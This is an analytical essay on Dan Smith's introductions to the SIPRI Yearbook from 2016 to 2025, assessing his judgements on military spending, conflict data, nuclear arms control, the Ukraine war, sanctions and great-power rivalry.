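# Dan Smith's introductions to the SIPRI Yearbook: international security from 2015 to 2024

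## The Yearbook, its introduction and the figures behind it

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studies armed conflict, military spending, the arms trade and arms control. The Swedish parliament set it up in 1966 as an independent foundation, after Prime Minister Tage Erlander had proposed a peace research institute to mark 150 years of peace in Sweden. Its main publication, the SIPRI Yearbook, is an annual review first published in 1969. SIPRI (2018) described that year's edition as combining original data on subjects such as military spending, arms transfers, nuclear forces and armed conflicts with analysis of arms control and international security. Dan Smith, the institute's director, wrote the introduction to each of the ten editions from 2016 to 2025. In these introductions he assessed international security year by year and argued that overall it had got worse.

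Smith came to SIPRI from peacebuilding, the practical work of helping societies settle violent conflicts and keep them settled. According to 38 North's *Dan Smith*, an author page on a website about North Korea, he directed the International Peace Research Institute in Oslo from 1993 to 2001 and led International Alert, a peacebuilding organisation in London, from 2003 to 2015. He also chaired the advisory group of the United Nations Peacebuilding Fund in 2010–11. His first two introductions kept the title of an earlier one, SIPRI's *International security, armaments and disarmament* (2014). The institute had already found "disturbing tendencies" and a world far from any global order in that edition, so the gloom predated Smith. From the 2018 edition on, he changed the title to pair international stability with human security, meaning the safety of people as distinct from states.

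SIPRI's own pages show which introductions Smith wrote. In a footnote to *International stability and human security in 2017*, the introduction to the 2018 edition, he listed his chapters for 2016 and 2017. The institute's website names him as author for the editions from 2018 to 2022 and for 2024, and Smith (2025), in *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge*, cited his 2023 introduction. The 2025 chapter was his last. Karim Haggag succeeded him as director in September 2025, and the introduction to the 2026 edition, SIPRI's *Systemic disruption and the future of peace research*, refers back to Smith's 2025 chapter.

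Each edition of the Yearbook mainly covers the year before its date, so the 2018 edition mainly covers 2017. Smith 

departed from this twice, and said so. Smith (2022), in *International stability and human security in 2021*, explained that Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February had changed the situation so much that the opening chapter had to cover it, although every other chapter kept to 2021. He did the same in the 2025 edition for the first months of Donald Trump's second presidency. Both introductions continue into the spring of the publication year, but their annual figures stop at the previous December. The 2022 edition therefore opens with a full-scale war in Europe but gives conflict figures for the year before the invasion.

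The introduction also differs in purpose from the chapters behind it. SIPRI's researchers compile their data from public sources by a consistent method, though Smith (2019), in *International stability and human security in 2018*, admitted that the sources still had deficiencies and that some key countries lacked transparency. In the introductions, he took totals from the data chapters, compared them with news reports and United Nations documents, and judged whether the world had become more or less secure. When he wrote of "deterioration", he was giving his own judgement of several indicators together, without a formula for weighing them.

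Smith also sometimes cited outside assessments, such as the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to express the danger of catastrophe as minutes to midnight. The clock stood at 17 minutes in 1991, 3 minutes in 2015 and 100 seconds in January 2020. Smith (2021), in *International stability and human security in 2020*, granted that the clock contains some subjective judgement but defended it as evidence-based and consistent. That may be right, but the people who set the clock were looking at much the same events as Smith, so their agreement with him adds little independent support.

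Smith did not find a steady decline in security. He described marked deterioration over a decade in the 2018 edition, no further deterioration in the 2019 edition, and a largely unchanged balance in the 2021 edition. He also found that security neither improved nor worsened during the year 2021. Yet according to the summary in *International stability and human security in 2023*, global security worsened throughout 2023, "as it has for the past decade". These statements are compatible only if the last one compares the start and end of the decade and leaves out the periods of little or no change in between.

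### Military spending

These verdicts rest mainly on two measures, military spending and armed conflict. The table gives both as Smith reported them from the 2018 edition onwards.

| Edition | Year covered | World military spending | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | Stable at a "high plateau" | Numbers back at the level of the early 1990s |
| 2019 | 2018 | Still high | Still high |
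| 2020 | 2019 | Rising | Persistently high |
| 2021 | 2020 | Rising, while most economies shrank | More conflicts, but deaths well below the peak of the Syrian war |
| 2022 | 2021 | Above $2 trillion | Little change in the number |
| 2023 | 2022 | $2.2 trillion | 56 countries |
| 2024 | 2023 | $2.44 trillion | Major wars in Gaza, Myanmar, Sudan and Ukraine |
| 2025 | 2024 | Over $2.7 trillion | More conflicts in the 2020s than in the previous three decades |

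In the 2018 edition, Smith wrote that military spending was on a stable plateau, above the level of the last cold war years. Four editions later, *International stability and human security in 2021* reported that spending had risen every year since 2015. The two descriptions are compatible if the first of those increases were small enough to look like a plateau at the time.

The dollar totals also overstate how fast military spending grew. A total in current dollars rises when governments buy more, but it also rises with prices and changes with the exchange rates used to convert roubles or yuan into dollars. Real growth corrects for these effects. Between 2022 and 2024 the current-dollar total rose by more than a fifth. According to SIPRI's expenditure data, real growth was 6.8 per cent in 2023 and 9.4 per cent in 2024, or about 17 per cent over the two years. Real spending therefore grew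 fast and accounted for most of the increase in the dollar total.

A third measure, the military burden, gives a quite different picture. It is military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Smith reported that the share was 2.5 per cent for the world in 2024. The comparable shares were 5.4 per cent in 1964 and 4.2 per cent in 1984, according to a World Bank estimate that uses SIPRI data. Spending of $2.7 trillion in 2024 implies a world GDP of about $108 trillion. At the 1984 share the world would have spent about $4.5 trillion that year, and at the 1964 share about $5.8 trillion.

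Military spending is therefore at a record in total, but not as a share of GDP, which is the measure called the burden. The summary of the 2024 edition used the phrase "highest-ever level" without specifying which measure it referred to. A year later Smith made the distinction himself and wrote that the burden was not exceptionally large by historical standards. It was less than half that of 1964. Two cold war years are admittedly a limited basis for a historical standard, and the burden can also rise without any new spending when GDP falls. In 2020 it rose both because spending increased and because most economies shrank during the pandemic.

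Smith argued that because states had carried a much heavier burden before, it would be unwise to assume that military spending had peaked, even though shifting budgets towards the military would be contentious and would leave other needs unmet. He added that European governments had announced further major increases in early 2025. These plans are the stronger evidence for his view, because the shares for 1964 and 1984 show only that economies can bear a higher burden, not that governments will choose one.

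Smith had been similarly cautious in the 2021 edition. He considered whether military spending might drop after the pandemic, as it had after the financial crisis of 2008–2009. Because many of the big spenders saw reasons to arm, he declined to predict a drop, and none occurred.

It is less clear how well these figures measure insecurity, because military spending reflects what governments can afford as well as what they fear. The total can rise because the world is more dangerous or because it is richer, so the recent pace of real growth in spending supports Smith's case better than the record total does.

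### Armed conflict

Smith repeatedly cited the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research programme at Uppsala University in Sweden, for the number of conflicts and deaths. Its researchers count a state-based armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them a government, fight over control of the government or of territory and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. Each conflict counts once, so an insurgency with 30 deaths adds as much to the total number of conflicts as the war in Ukraine.

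The rule also excludes many killings. Smith cited estimates that murders linked to organised crime in Mexico exceeded 100,000 between 2006 and 2017, and observed that criminal violence can be as lethal as civil war. A count of state-based conflicts excludes most of those deaths because the killers were not fighting for control of the state or part of its territory. Smith discussed them under human security.

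The 2023 edition reports armed conflict in 56 countries in 2022, compared with fewer than 30 in 2010. This near-doubling is unreliable as a ratio because the two figures probably come from different datasets. For its 2022 figures, SIPRI's conflict chapter relied on the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which logs individual violent events. ACLED did not yet cover the whole world in 2010, so the earlier figure most likely comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Counts of countries also differ from counts of conflicts, since a country with three separate insurgencies appears once in a list of countries and three times in a list of conflicts.

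The direction of change is better supported because it does not depend on that pair of numbers. In the 2018 edition, Smith had already reported, drawing on the work of Uppsala's researchers, that the yearly number of conflicts had returned to its level at the end of the cold war. That comparison uses one dataset and one definition.

Later editions changed the count slightly. In the 2024 edition, SIPRI put the number of countries at war at 55 for 2022, one fewer than before, and 52 for 2023. While the number of countries fell, its estimate of deaths rose from about 153,000 to about 171,000. The reverse was true in 2020, when the number of conflicts rose but deaths worldwide stayed far below their level at the height of the Syrian war, despite a rise of about 40 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. "More conflict" can therefore mean either that war has spread or that it has killed more people.

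In the 2025 edition, Smith wrote that the 2020s had so far brought more numerous conflicts than the previous three decades, with higher war fatalities and more displacement. The claim about fatalities depends on which deaths are counted. Uppsala's researchers record massacres of unarmed civilians separately from deaths in battle. Including those massacres would make the 1990s look much worse, because the Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed more people than all the battles of any recent year.

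The figures are uncertain even within a category. Smith warned in the same chapter that data on war deaths is always unclear. He gave a range of 70,000 to 100,000 for Ukrainian war deaths. For Gaza, he cited Palestinian sources that reported some 45,500 dead by the end of 2024 and a study in the medical journal *The Lancet* that estimated at least 64,000 by June of that year. The gap between the two Gaza figures is slightly larger than the increase in SIPRI's estimate of deaths worldwide from 2022 to 2023. A change of that size from one year to the next cannot show whether war is becoming deadlier; a change sustained over several years in a single dataset is much better evidence.

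## From the 2016 to the 2021 edition: rivalry, arms control and the pandemic

### Violence and agreement in 2015 and 2016

Smith (2016), in *International security, armaments and disarmament*, wrote that 2015 could easily be called one of the darkest years since the end of the cold war. Fifty armed conflicts were active, as many as in 1990. Some 60 million people were refugees or displaced, the most since the United Nations (UN) founded its refugee agency in 1950. Terrorists killed tourists on a Tunisian beach, attacked Paris twice and brought down a Russian airliner over Egypt with 224 people on board.

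In the same year, governments reached three major agreements. In July, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In September, UN members adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030 that include ending extreme poverty and hunger. In December, governments committed in the Paris Agreement to keep global warming well below 2°C. Smith took these agreements as a sign that international institutions still worked, though he warned that signing them was easier than carrying them out. He thought the Iran deal had strong prospects because it was narrow and well drafted, whereas the other two required changes in whole economies. However, the Iran deal was the first of the three to break down.

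Smith also suspected that conflict was rising because the institutions behind an earlier surge of international peacemaking were becoming less effective. The *Human Security Report* of 2005 had attributed the decline in wars after the mid-1990s to that surge. The conflict in Ukraine fitted this explanation. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe oversaw the talks that led to the Minsk II ceasefire in February 2015, but renewed fighting killed about 1,000 people within five months. The wars in Syria, Libya and Yemen fitted it less well, since they grew out of the Arab uprisings of 2011 and the collapse of governments there. Smith accepted that weaker institutions could not be the whole explanation.

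The next year brought no comparable agreements. Smith (2017), in a chapter of the same title, reported that nearly all the major global indicators for peace and security had worsened. Some had not moved far. Real military spending rose by 0.4 per cent, and arms transfers in 2012–16 were 8.4 per cent higher than in the previous five years. Doubt about international institutions was new in the 2017 edition. Britain had voted to leave the European Union, and the United States had elected Donald Trump, who had called NATO obsolete. Russia and the United States, both members of the UN Security Council, often supported different sides in Syria, which left the UN little room to mediate.

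Smith still described a balance between positive and negative developments. The Paris Agreement entered into force in 2016, Iran began to carry out its nuclear deal on time, and Colombia's government made peace with the FARC guerrillas after half a century of war. But Smith wrote that by the end of the year the balance seemed to be tipping towards the negative.

He set this against the longer background of the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human activity is the main force shaping the Earth. Smith wrote that a geological congress had adopted the name in 2016, but a working group had only recommended it, and the geologists' international union rejected the proposal in 2024. His argument, which does not depend on the name, was that environmental change required more cooperation than ever just as great-power rivalry was making cooperation harder.

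### Russia, China and the United States

In the 2018 edition, Smith concluded that security had deteriorated markedly over the previous decade. He was more guarded about 2017 itself, writing that some risks had intensified while governments were managing others effectively.

Relations between Russia and the West were among the risks that had grown. Smith treated Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its part in the war in eastern Ukraine as decisive in a decline that had begun earlier. Russia had fought Georgia in 2008 and objected to US missile defences, and it regarded many arms control agreements as products of its weakness in the 1990s. He argued that after Crimea Russia had no medium-term prospect of integration with the West and aimed instead to become the pivotal power of Eurasia, as its military intervention in Syria from 2015 showed. He cautioned against calling this a new cold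 war, because the confrontation was now only one of several that mattered.

China's disputes developed less evenly. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected its historical claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the ruling. Tensions eased in 2017, when China agreed to negotiate a code of conduct with its South East Asian neighbours and to set up a contact mechanism with Japan to prevent clashes. But that summer, Chinese and Indian troops faced each other for more than two months over a road in territory that both China and Bhutan claim.

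By the 2019 edition, China's rivalry with the United States had become the larger concern. During 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods, and China retaliated with tariffs on $110 billion of US goods. In September a US and a Chinese warship passed within 40 metres of each other. Smith found it odd that no great power was strongly committed to the status quo. He could understand why China, as a rising power, and Russia, which felt that it had lost out in the 1990s, wanted changes, but the United States had shaped many of the institutions it now opposed and had long benefited from them. He left open whether this opposition was a passing effect of the Trump administration or the return of an older American distrust of alliances.

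### The crisis of nuclear arms control

A dispute about one missile started what Smith, in the 2019 edition, called the crisis of nuclear arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It eliminated a class of weapons that had threatened Europe.

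Missile defence had strained relations between Russia and the United States long before the INF Treaty was in danger. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted such defences. Russia objected that effective defences would weaken its ability to retaliate, especially from 2007, when the United States planned to put some in eastern Europe. NATO replied that they were meant for threats from outside the region, mainly Iran. In 2008 Russia reportedly began testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range prohibited by the INF Treaty. Smith conceded that nobody could prove a connection between missile defence and the new missile, but he found one plausible. Because missiles take years to develop, the US withdrawal in 2002 is more likely to have influenced Russia than the plans of 2007.

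The United States raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and made its accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of three violations. It said that the Americans used banned missiles as targets in tests, that some of their drones were in effect cruise missiles, and that their defence system in Europe could also launch banned missiles. The treaty's commission for such complaints did not meet between 2003 and 2016, and its meetings in 2016 and 2017 achieved nothing.

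NATO's position hardened during 2018. In July its leaders called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". On 20 October Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. In December NATO's foreign ministers fully endorsed the US finding that Russia was in violation, partly because French and Dutch intelligence services said they had verified it independently. The United States completed its withdrawal in August 2019 and tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned the same month. Russia suspended its obligations too.

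Smith saw a "root-and-branch" crisis because the two governments had nothing ready to replace what they were losing. They were not discussing a successor to New START, the treaty on their long-range weapons, and both were modernising their arsenals. The Trump administration also planned new low-yield warheads, which it said would deter more kinds of attack. Critics feared smaller weapons would make nuclear war easier to start. Some US officials and analysts believed Russia intended to use nuclear weapons early in a losing war to end it on favourable terms. Smith found no clear evidence that Russia had adopted this idea, and judged from official statements that both countries had about the same threshold for using nuclear weapons. Such statements are weak evidence, since governments write them partly to influence their adversaries.

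The Iran deal failed for different reasons. Its parties were Iran, the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed it in a binding resolution. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment until about 2030, and monitoring for longer. Enrichment can produce material for reactor fuel or bombs. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitored the deal, found that Iran was complying.

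Trump announced the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions from August. The sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, because their banks depended on access to the US financial system. European governments set up a separate payment channel, but it did not keep Iranian oil exports flowing. In May 2019 the United States ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, and Iran began to abandon its own commitments. Smith (2020), in *International stability and human security in 2019*, considered the deal largely non-functional by the end of that year. He noted the paradox that a government worried about an Iranian bomb had undermined the agreement that would prevent one.

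Smith wrote that the US withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal for political reasons, with no technical basis in the agreement or in Iran's conduct. He was right about Iran's conduct. But critics also objected that the main limits would expire, and Iran's compliance in 2018 did not address their concern about the 2030s. Smith mentioned this objection in the 2019 edition without answering it. In the next edition he discussed only the complaints that the deal left out Iran's missiles and regional policy. His case is stronger if withdrawal is compared with staying in the deal, because withdrawal ended limits in 2019 that would otherwise have lasted another decade.

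The 2019 edition's verdict of "no further deterioration" seems surprising, since both agreements were failing. But Smith weighed these failures against the peace accord between Ethiopia and Eritrea, a ceasefire for the Yemeni port of Hodeidah and, above all, the thaw in Korea. Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, had met in Singapore in June 2018 and agreed in general terms on denuclearisation. Smith defended the vagueness as arguably what a first summit needed. By early 2019 the two governments still understood "denuclearisation" differently. The thaw had lasted less than a year when their second summit, in Hanoi that February, ended without a joint statement because of a dispute over sanctions.

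### From crisis to chronic crisis

The 2020 edition returned to describing a worsening trend, although Smith acknowledged that the overall judgement was partly subjective. By one count, deaths in conflict had fallen by 17 per cent in 2019, but he was pessimistic because of the state of arms control and two confrontations that could have become wars between states.

In the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a third of internationally traded oil, unknown attackers damaged several tankers in May and June. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. Iran then shot down a US drone, and Trump reportedly approved air strikes in response but called them off minutes before they were due. In September drone and missile attacks temporarily halted about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. In Kashmir, a bomb killed more than 40 Indian paramilitary police in February. India responded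 with its first air strikes across the dividing line since 1971, and Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, struck back. Smith was most troubled that neither the UN nor an uninvolved great power managed these crises, though they had managed others in the past.

Smith now called the arms control crisis "chronic". He did not define the word, but his account suggests that every way out had become blocked. The INF Treaty had ended, the Iran deal barely functioned and talks with North Korea had stalled. The United States wanted China to join any new negotiations. China refused, arguing that Russia and the United States held over 90 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads while it held about 2 per cent. Both positions had some logic, in Smith's view, which made the deadlock harder to break. Many states without nuclear weapons had also lost patience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968,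 under which the recognised nuclear powers had promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Smith did see one precedent for restraint in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which limited long-range weapons. The United States never ratified it, yet both superpowers informally kept to its limits during the hostile years that followed. He believed this had helped prepare the agreements of the later 1980s.

### Chemical weapons, law and climate change

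Smith treats chemical weapons in these introductions as a test of whether states still respect the treaties they have signed. In the 2017 edition he noted confirmed use in Iraq and Syria. He wrote more on the subject after two incidents in 2018. In March attackers used novichok, a military nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and a woman later died after handling a discarded container. In April a suspected chemical attack killed dozens of civilians in Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at Syrian sites six days later, before the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could investigate.

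Smith called Russia's shifting explanations of Douma barely believable, but he also criticised the missile strikes. He argued that they had no visible effect on the Syrian government and weakened respect for the law they were meant to uphold, and that waiting could have produced greater international unity. His own evidence makes that last claim doubtful. The OPCW was to establish whether an attack had happened and with what substance, but the joint UN mechanism that had assigned blame for earlier attacks had expired in November 2017, after Russia vetoed its renewal. An investigation might have settled the facts about the chemical without making Russia any more willing to condemn its ally.

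In the 2020 edition Smith placed the strikes in a longer list of cases in which governments ignored or bent the law, including Russia's annexation of Crimea, China's rejection of the South China Sea ruling and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in a Saudi consulate. He added a strange minor case in which Trump pressed Sweden's government to free an American rapper awaiting trial, though Swedish courts are independent. Smith suggested that the disincentives to such behaviour might be weakening. His list shows that violations were common, but he did not compare it with an earlier period, and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 makes it hard to assume that states used to be more law-abiding.

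Smith gave climate change more space from one edition to the next. He argued that drought, floods and extreme heat reduce supplies of food and water, and that where governments are weak or corrupt, shortages can contribute to unrest and war. SIPRI's researchers had found in Somalia that such disasters undermined attempts to build state institutions and strengthened militias. Governments and the UN were slow to respond. In 2017 the Security Council recognised climate change as a cause of insecurity around Lake Chad, yet the UN report it requested on the region did not mention climate. By the end of 2019 only Gambia and Morocco were on course for the emission cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. Smith warned that without such cuts, and preparation for the warming already unavoidable, the security problems of the 2030s could become unmanageable for many countries. Climate change is a reason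 to expect trouble later, but because its pressure builds slowly, it does little to explain why he judged one year worse than the one before.

### The pandemic year

For 2020, Smith found the balance largely unchanged after a decade of sharp decline, and admitted that this might seem too optimistic in the year of Covid-19. He noted that military spending and the number of conflicts rose, while arms transfers held roughly steady and war deaths fell significantly. The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies, which allows members to make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. In most of the world's flashpoints, restraint largely balanced the risk of escalation. A year earlier, Smith had given little credit for restraint in the Gulf and Kashmir, which had also avoided war.

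Smith counted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a gain. A UN conference had adopted it in 2017 with 122 votes, and by late 2020 enough states had ratified it for it to enter into force in January 2021. Its supporters hope to stigmatise nuclear weapons until the states that have them feel compelled to disarm. But the treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state had done so.

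The verdict depended most on how Smith treated the pandemic. Governments had recorded about 82 million infections and 1.8 million deaths by the end of 2020, and he thought both figures were probably far too low. Economic output fell in all but 20 countries, progress against poverty reversed after three decades, domestic violence increased, and democracy deteriorated in many places. But the pandemic had little direct effect on how armed groups and governments fought wars, and Smith treated its economic and political damage mainly as a possible source of insecurity in later years.

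That reasoning is convincing for international stability but much less so for human security, which Smith had tied to people's well-being in the 2019 edition. Recorded Covid-19 deaths in 2020 were more than ten times SIPRI's estimate of conflict deaths in 2022, when war killed far more people than in 2020. By his own definition, people were less secure at the end of 2020 than at the beginning, even if relations between states had not become more dangerous.

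The US presidential election in November did not change the balance much either. Joe Biden's victory removed an administration that had challenged many parts of the international system, but Smith expected rivalry with China and Russia to continue. Trump's policies kept considerable support at home, so other governments would have to ask how far they could rely on American commitments, a caution that Trump's return to office in 2025 bore out.

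## From the 2022 to the 2025 edition: Ukraine, Gaza and a disputed world order

### The invasion of Ukraine

Smith opened the 2022 edition with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, which he called a "watershed moment". He attributed the shock to a permanent member of the UN Security Council breaching the UN Charter by attacking a neighbour, while its spokespeople refused to rule out using nuclear weapons. He rejected the common view that the shock came from war returning to a peaceful Europe, since wars had broken out in the former Yugoslavia and Chechnya in the 1990s, in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine itself in 2014.

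Russia had also broken the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States undertook to respect Ukraine's borders and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory. Smith defended Ukraine's decision, arguing that it could not have controlled the weapons properly and that terrorists might have stolen some. He added that nuclear weapons do not guarantee safety from attack, since China and the Soviet Union fought in 1969 and India and Pakistan have clashed since 1999. This second argument is weaker than the first, because those were limited border clashes and are weak evidence on whether Russia would have marched on the capital of a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

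In March 2022 the UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Speaking in the Security Council three days before the invasion, Kenya's ambassador had criticised Russia and also other powerful states, including Council members, for disregarding international law. Smith called this a valuable challenge to the West's assumption that it held the moral high ground.

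A year later, *International stability and human security in 2022* (Smith, 2023) argued that the wider significance of the war in Ukraine did not lie in its scale. The war in the Ethiopian region of Tigray had almost certainly killed more people, with estimates of 300,000 to 600,000 civilian deaths over two years. In Ukraine, the UN had counted about 8,000 civilian deaths in the first year, a figure it considered far too low, and British intelligence estimated 40,000 to 60,000 Russian deaths. The comparison supports Smith's point that the war in Ukraine was not unique in scale, but it cannot establish how much deadlier the war in Tigray was, because the Tigray estimates cover a longer period and include deaths from hunger and lack of medical care.

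In Smith's account, the war in Ukraine affected more countries partly because it disrupted food supplies. Russia and Ukraine produced more than half of the world's sunflower oil, 19 per cent of its barley and 14 per cent of its wheat. Ukraine also supplied about half the wheat that the World Food Programme distributed. Russia mined and blockaded Ukraine's Black Sea ports, and by the end of 2022 the fighting had put a quarter of Ukraine's farmland out of use. In July 2022 the UN and Türkiye brokered a deal to let grain ships sail again. Smith thought it fragile, and Russia left it a year later. His production figures show how exposed other countries were, but not how much of the hunger the war caused, because hunger had been rising since 2017 and the pandemic had already pushed up food prices sharply in 2021.

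The other reason was that great powers were clashing. The United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, and both Russia and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution. Smith feared a return to the paralysis of the cold war. At the end of 2022 the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe could not even agree on a budget. The damage to the UN was only partial, though. Its envoy had brokered a truce in Yemen in April 2022, and the Council kept renewing the mandates of peacekeeping missions.

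In January 2023 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock from 100 to 90 seconds to midnight, the closest since the clock began in 1947. Smith agreed that this was one of the most dangerous periods since the Second World War, without fully endorsing the *Bulletin*'s view that it was the worst. In the same chapter he wrote that the risk of nuclear use is always real but always low. These judgements are compatible if a low risk can still grow, but the clock gives no probability to show by how much. The *Bulletin* left the clock at 90 seconds in January 2024 and warned that this did not mean the world was stable. A year later it moved the clock to 89 seconds, but Smith did not mention the clock in the 2025 edition.

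### Russia's aims and the promise about NATO

Russian leaders gave several reasons for the war. President Vladimir Putin spoke of removing Ukraine's leaders, whom he called criminals and neo-Nazis, and at times denied that Ukraine had any historical right to exist. Other statements limited the aim to protecting Russians in the eastern provinces of Donetsk and Luhansk. Smith observed that these goals do not contradict each other but could call for different strategies. Russian forces tried to take Kyiv, and in September 2022 Russia announced the annexation of four provinces, which suggests that its aims were not limited to protecting Russians in Donetsk and Luhansk.

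In the 2024 edition, Smith distinguished Russia's political, strategic and cultural motives for the war in Ukraine. Putin believed that the West was denying Russia its place as a great power. Russia's military had some reason for alarm as NATO's borders moved closer, and its leaders wrongly expected an easy victory. Many Russians also felt that Ukraine belonged with them. Smith praised a Chinese think tank for combining history and culture in its explanation. It argued that Russia could not accept losing its dominance over the East Slavic world and that Ukraine wanted to be free of that dominance.

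Smith also discussed Sergei Karaganov, a Russian commentator who blamed the war on the failure of Western elites and the rise of other powers. Smith concluded from this that Russian and Western observers agreed on one thing, that the war was about world order as well as Ukraine. But a government or its supporters may describe a war of conquest that way to win sympathy abroad, so Karaganov's explanation is weak evidence of why Russia attacked.

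Russia also complained that NATO had broken a promise not to expand eastwards. Smith found that NATO had made no formal commitment, but that Western ministers had given Soviet leaders spoken assurances. The German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said that NATO would not grow to the east. A few days later his US counterpart, James Baker, offered "ironclad guarantees" in Moscow, but soon modified them. Smith dated these remarks to 1991, but Genscher and Baker made them in early 1990, when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, still existed and governments were negotiating German unification. The earlier date makes it harder to read the remarks as a considered policy on whether Poland or Ukraine might join NATO.

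Published accounts differ on how much the assurances meant. Smith cited work by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, which used declassified records to show what Western leaders had told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Robert Zoellick, who helped negotiate German unification for the United States, insisted that there had been no promise. Smith thought the Russian view rested on a misunderstanding. He pointed out that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, accepted Poland's right to join NATO in 1993, and that a 1997 agreement between Russia and NATO referred to "new members". "Misunderstanding" is slightly generous to NATO, because Soviet leaders had heard the assurances correctly but made the mistake of relying on them without a treaty.

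Smith accepted that NATO might have handled enlargement better, but saw no moral equivalence between diplomatic errors in the 1990s and an invasion with systematic attacks on civilians. His conclusion holds even if a promise not to enlarge was broken, since that would not have entitled Russia to invade.

The invasion also led to the NATO enlargement that Russia had wanted to prevent. In December 2021 Russia had proposed treaties under which NATO would admit no new members, but within months Finland and Sweden had applied to join. Smith thought Ukraine would probably join eventually too, unless Russia conquered it. That looked much less likely by February 2025, when Donald Trump called Ukrainian membership impractical.

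### Whether sanctions worked

Western governments responded to the invasion with the broadest sanctions imposed on a major economy since the Second World War. In the 2022 edition, Smith considered sanctions an effective moral signal but a poor way to change a government's policy. A year later he cited the historian Nicholas Mulder, who had reported that only one in three uses of sanctions in the twentieth century at least partly achieved its political goals.

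The European Union and the US government assessed the sanctions more favourably, finding that they had reduced Russia's growth and its supply of components for military equipment. Smith replied in the 2024 edition that the Russian economy was not cracking. Russia had raised interest rates to 15 per cent to control inflation, but it was still selling its energy, was trading through third countries and had partly converted its economy to war production. He saw no sign that the sanctions were changing Russian policy.

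The two sides were partly applying different tests. Smith asked whether sanctions hurt the economy and whether they changed the government's behaviour. Sanctions can also limit what an army can buy, even if the government never changes its mind. If that is the aim, Smith's evidence about trade through third countries counts against sanctions more than the fact that the war continued. The European and US assessments deserve some caution, since the governments that imposed the sanctions wrote them. Smith accepted that the long-term harm could be serious, because Russia was drawing down its reserves and planned to spend at least 7 per cent of national income on its military in 2024. A success rate of one in three is less discouraging if the alternatives are to do nothing or to fight Russia directly.

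### China, Russia and the United States

Less than three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the leaders of China and Russia declared that their friendship had no limits. US President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen later described a global contest between democracy and autocracy. Smith objected that this treated two governments with different interests as a single bloc. China had abstained when the General Assembly condemned the invasion, but so had India, the largest democracy. China sold Russia equipment parts and reportedly drones, but observers had recorded no deliveries of complete weapon systems. It also bought Russian energy at discounts of up to 40 per cent, which Smith thought could be exploitation as easily as support.

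Smith expected China's and Russia's interests to remain different. China still needed Western markets, while Russia had lost much of its energy trade with Europe. China was also rising while Russia declined, and Russia's military spending was less than a third of China's. Smith inferred that any alliance between them would be unequal, with China in charge. This is a good argument against treating them as one actor, but it does not rule out a close alliance, because alliances, including NATO, are often unequal. China's purchases also helped to pay for Russia's war, even at a discount.

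China's relations with the United States worsened mainly over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. China responded by holding military exercises and suspending cooperation with the United States on several issues, including climate change. Over the year it sent 1,727 aircraft into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, almost twice as many as in 2021. The zone is a buffer outside Taiwan's airspace, so these flights put pressure on Taiwan without entering its territory.

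For half a century the United States had been deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan. Biden said repeatedly that it would, though US diplomats qualified his remarks, and in 2023 his administration began to send Taiwan weapons from US stocks. Smith was concerned that the region had no forum of its own where governments could discuss such disputes, while more foreign navies were arriving. But the rivalry between China and the United States had limits. Their trade flourished despite the tariffs of 2018, and in November 2023 they agreed to revive their joint work on climate change.

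### Several sets of rules and a divided Council

In the 2024 edition, Smith asked how these conflicts were affecting world order, meaning the way institutions, treaties, laws and norms arrange international relations. Western politicians often accuse Russia of attacking "the rules-based international order". Smith cited Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, who had argued that no single such order exists. There are separate rules for war, trade, refugees, human rights and the environment, and there are also unwritten norms. A government can respect some of these and break others, so the Western phrase conceals which rules are in dispute.

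Governments also disagree about whether the existing rules are fair. The main institutions date from the 1940s, when European empires still ruled much of Africa and Asia. The leaders of Brazil, China, India and Russia have called for change. Smith thought the order's long survival could mean either that it was out of date or that it contained something worth keeping. All five permanent members of the Security Council accept that it could be enlarged, but they disagree on how. Smith warned that adding permanent members could make consensus harder. Others want a larger role for the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

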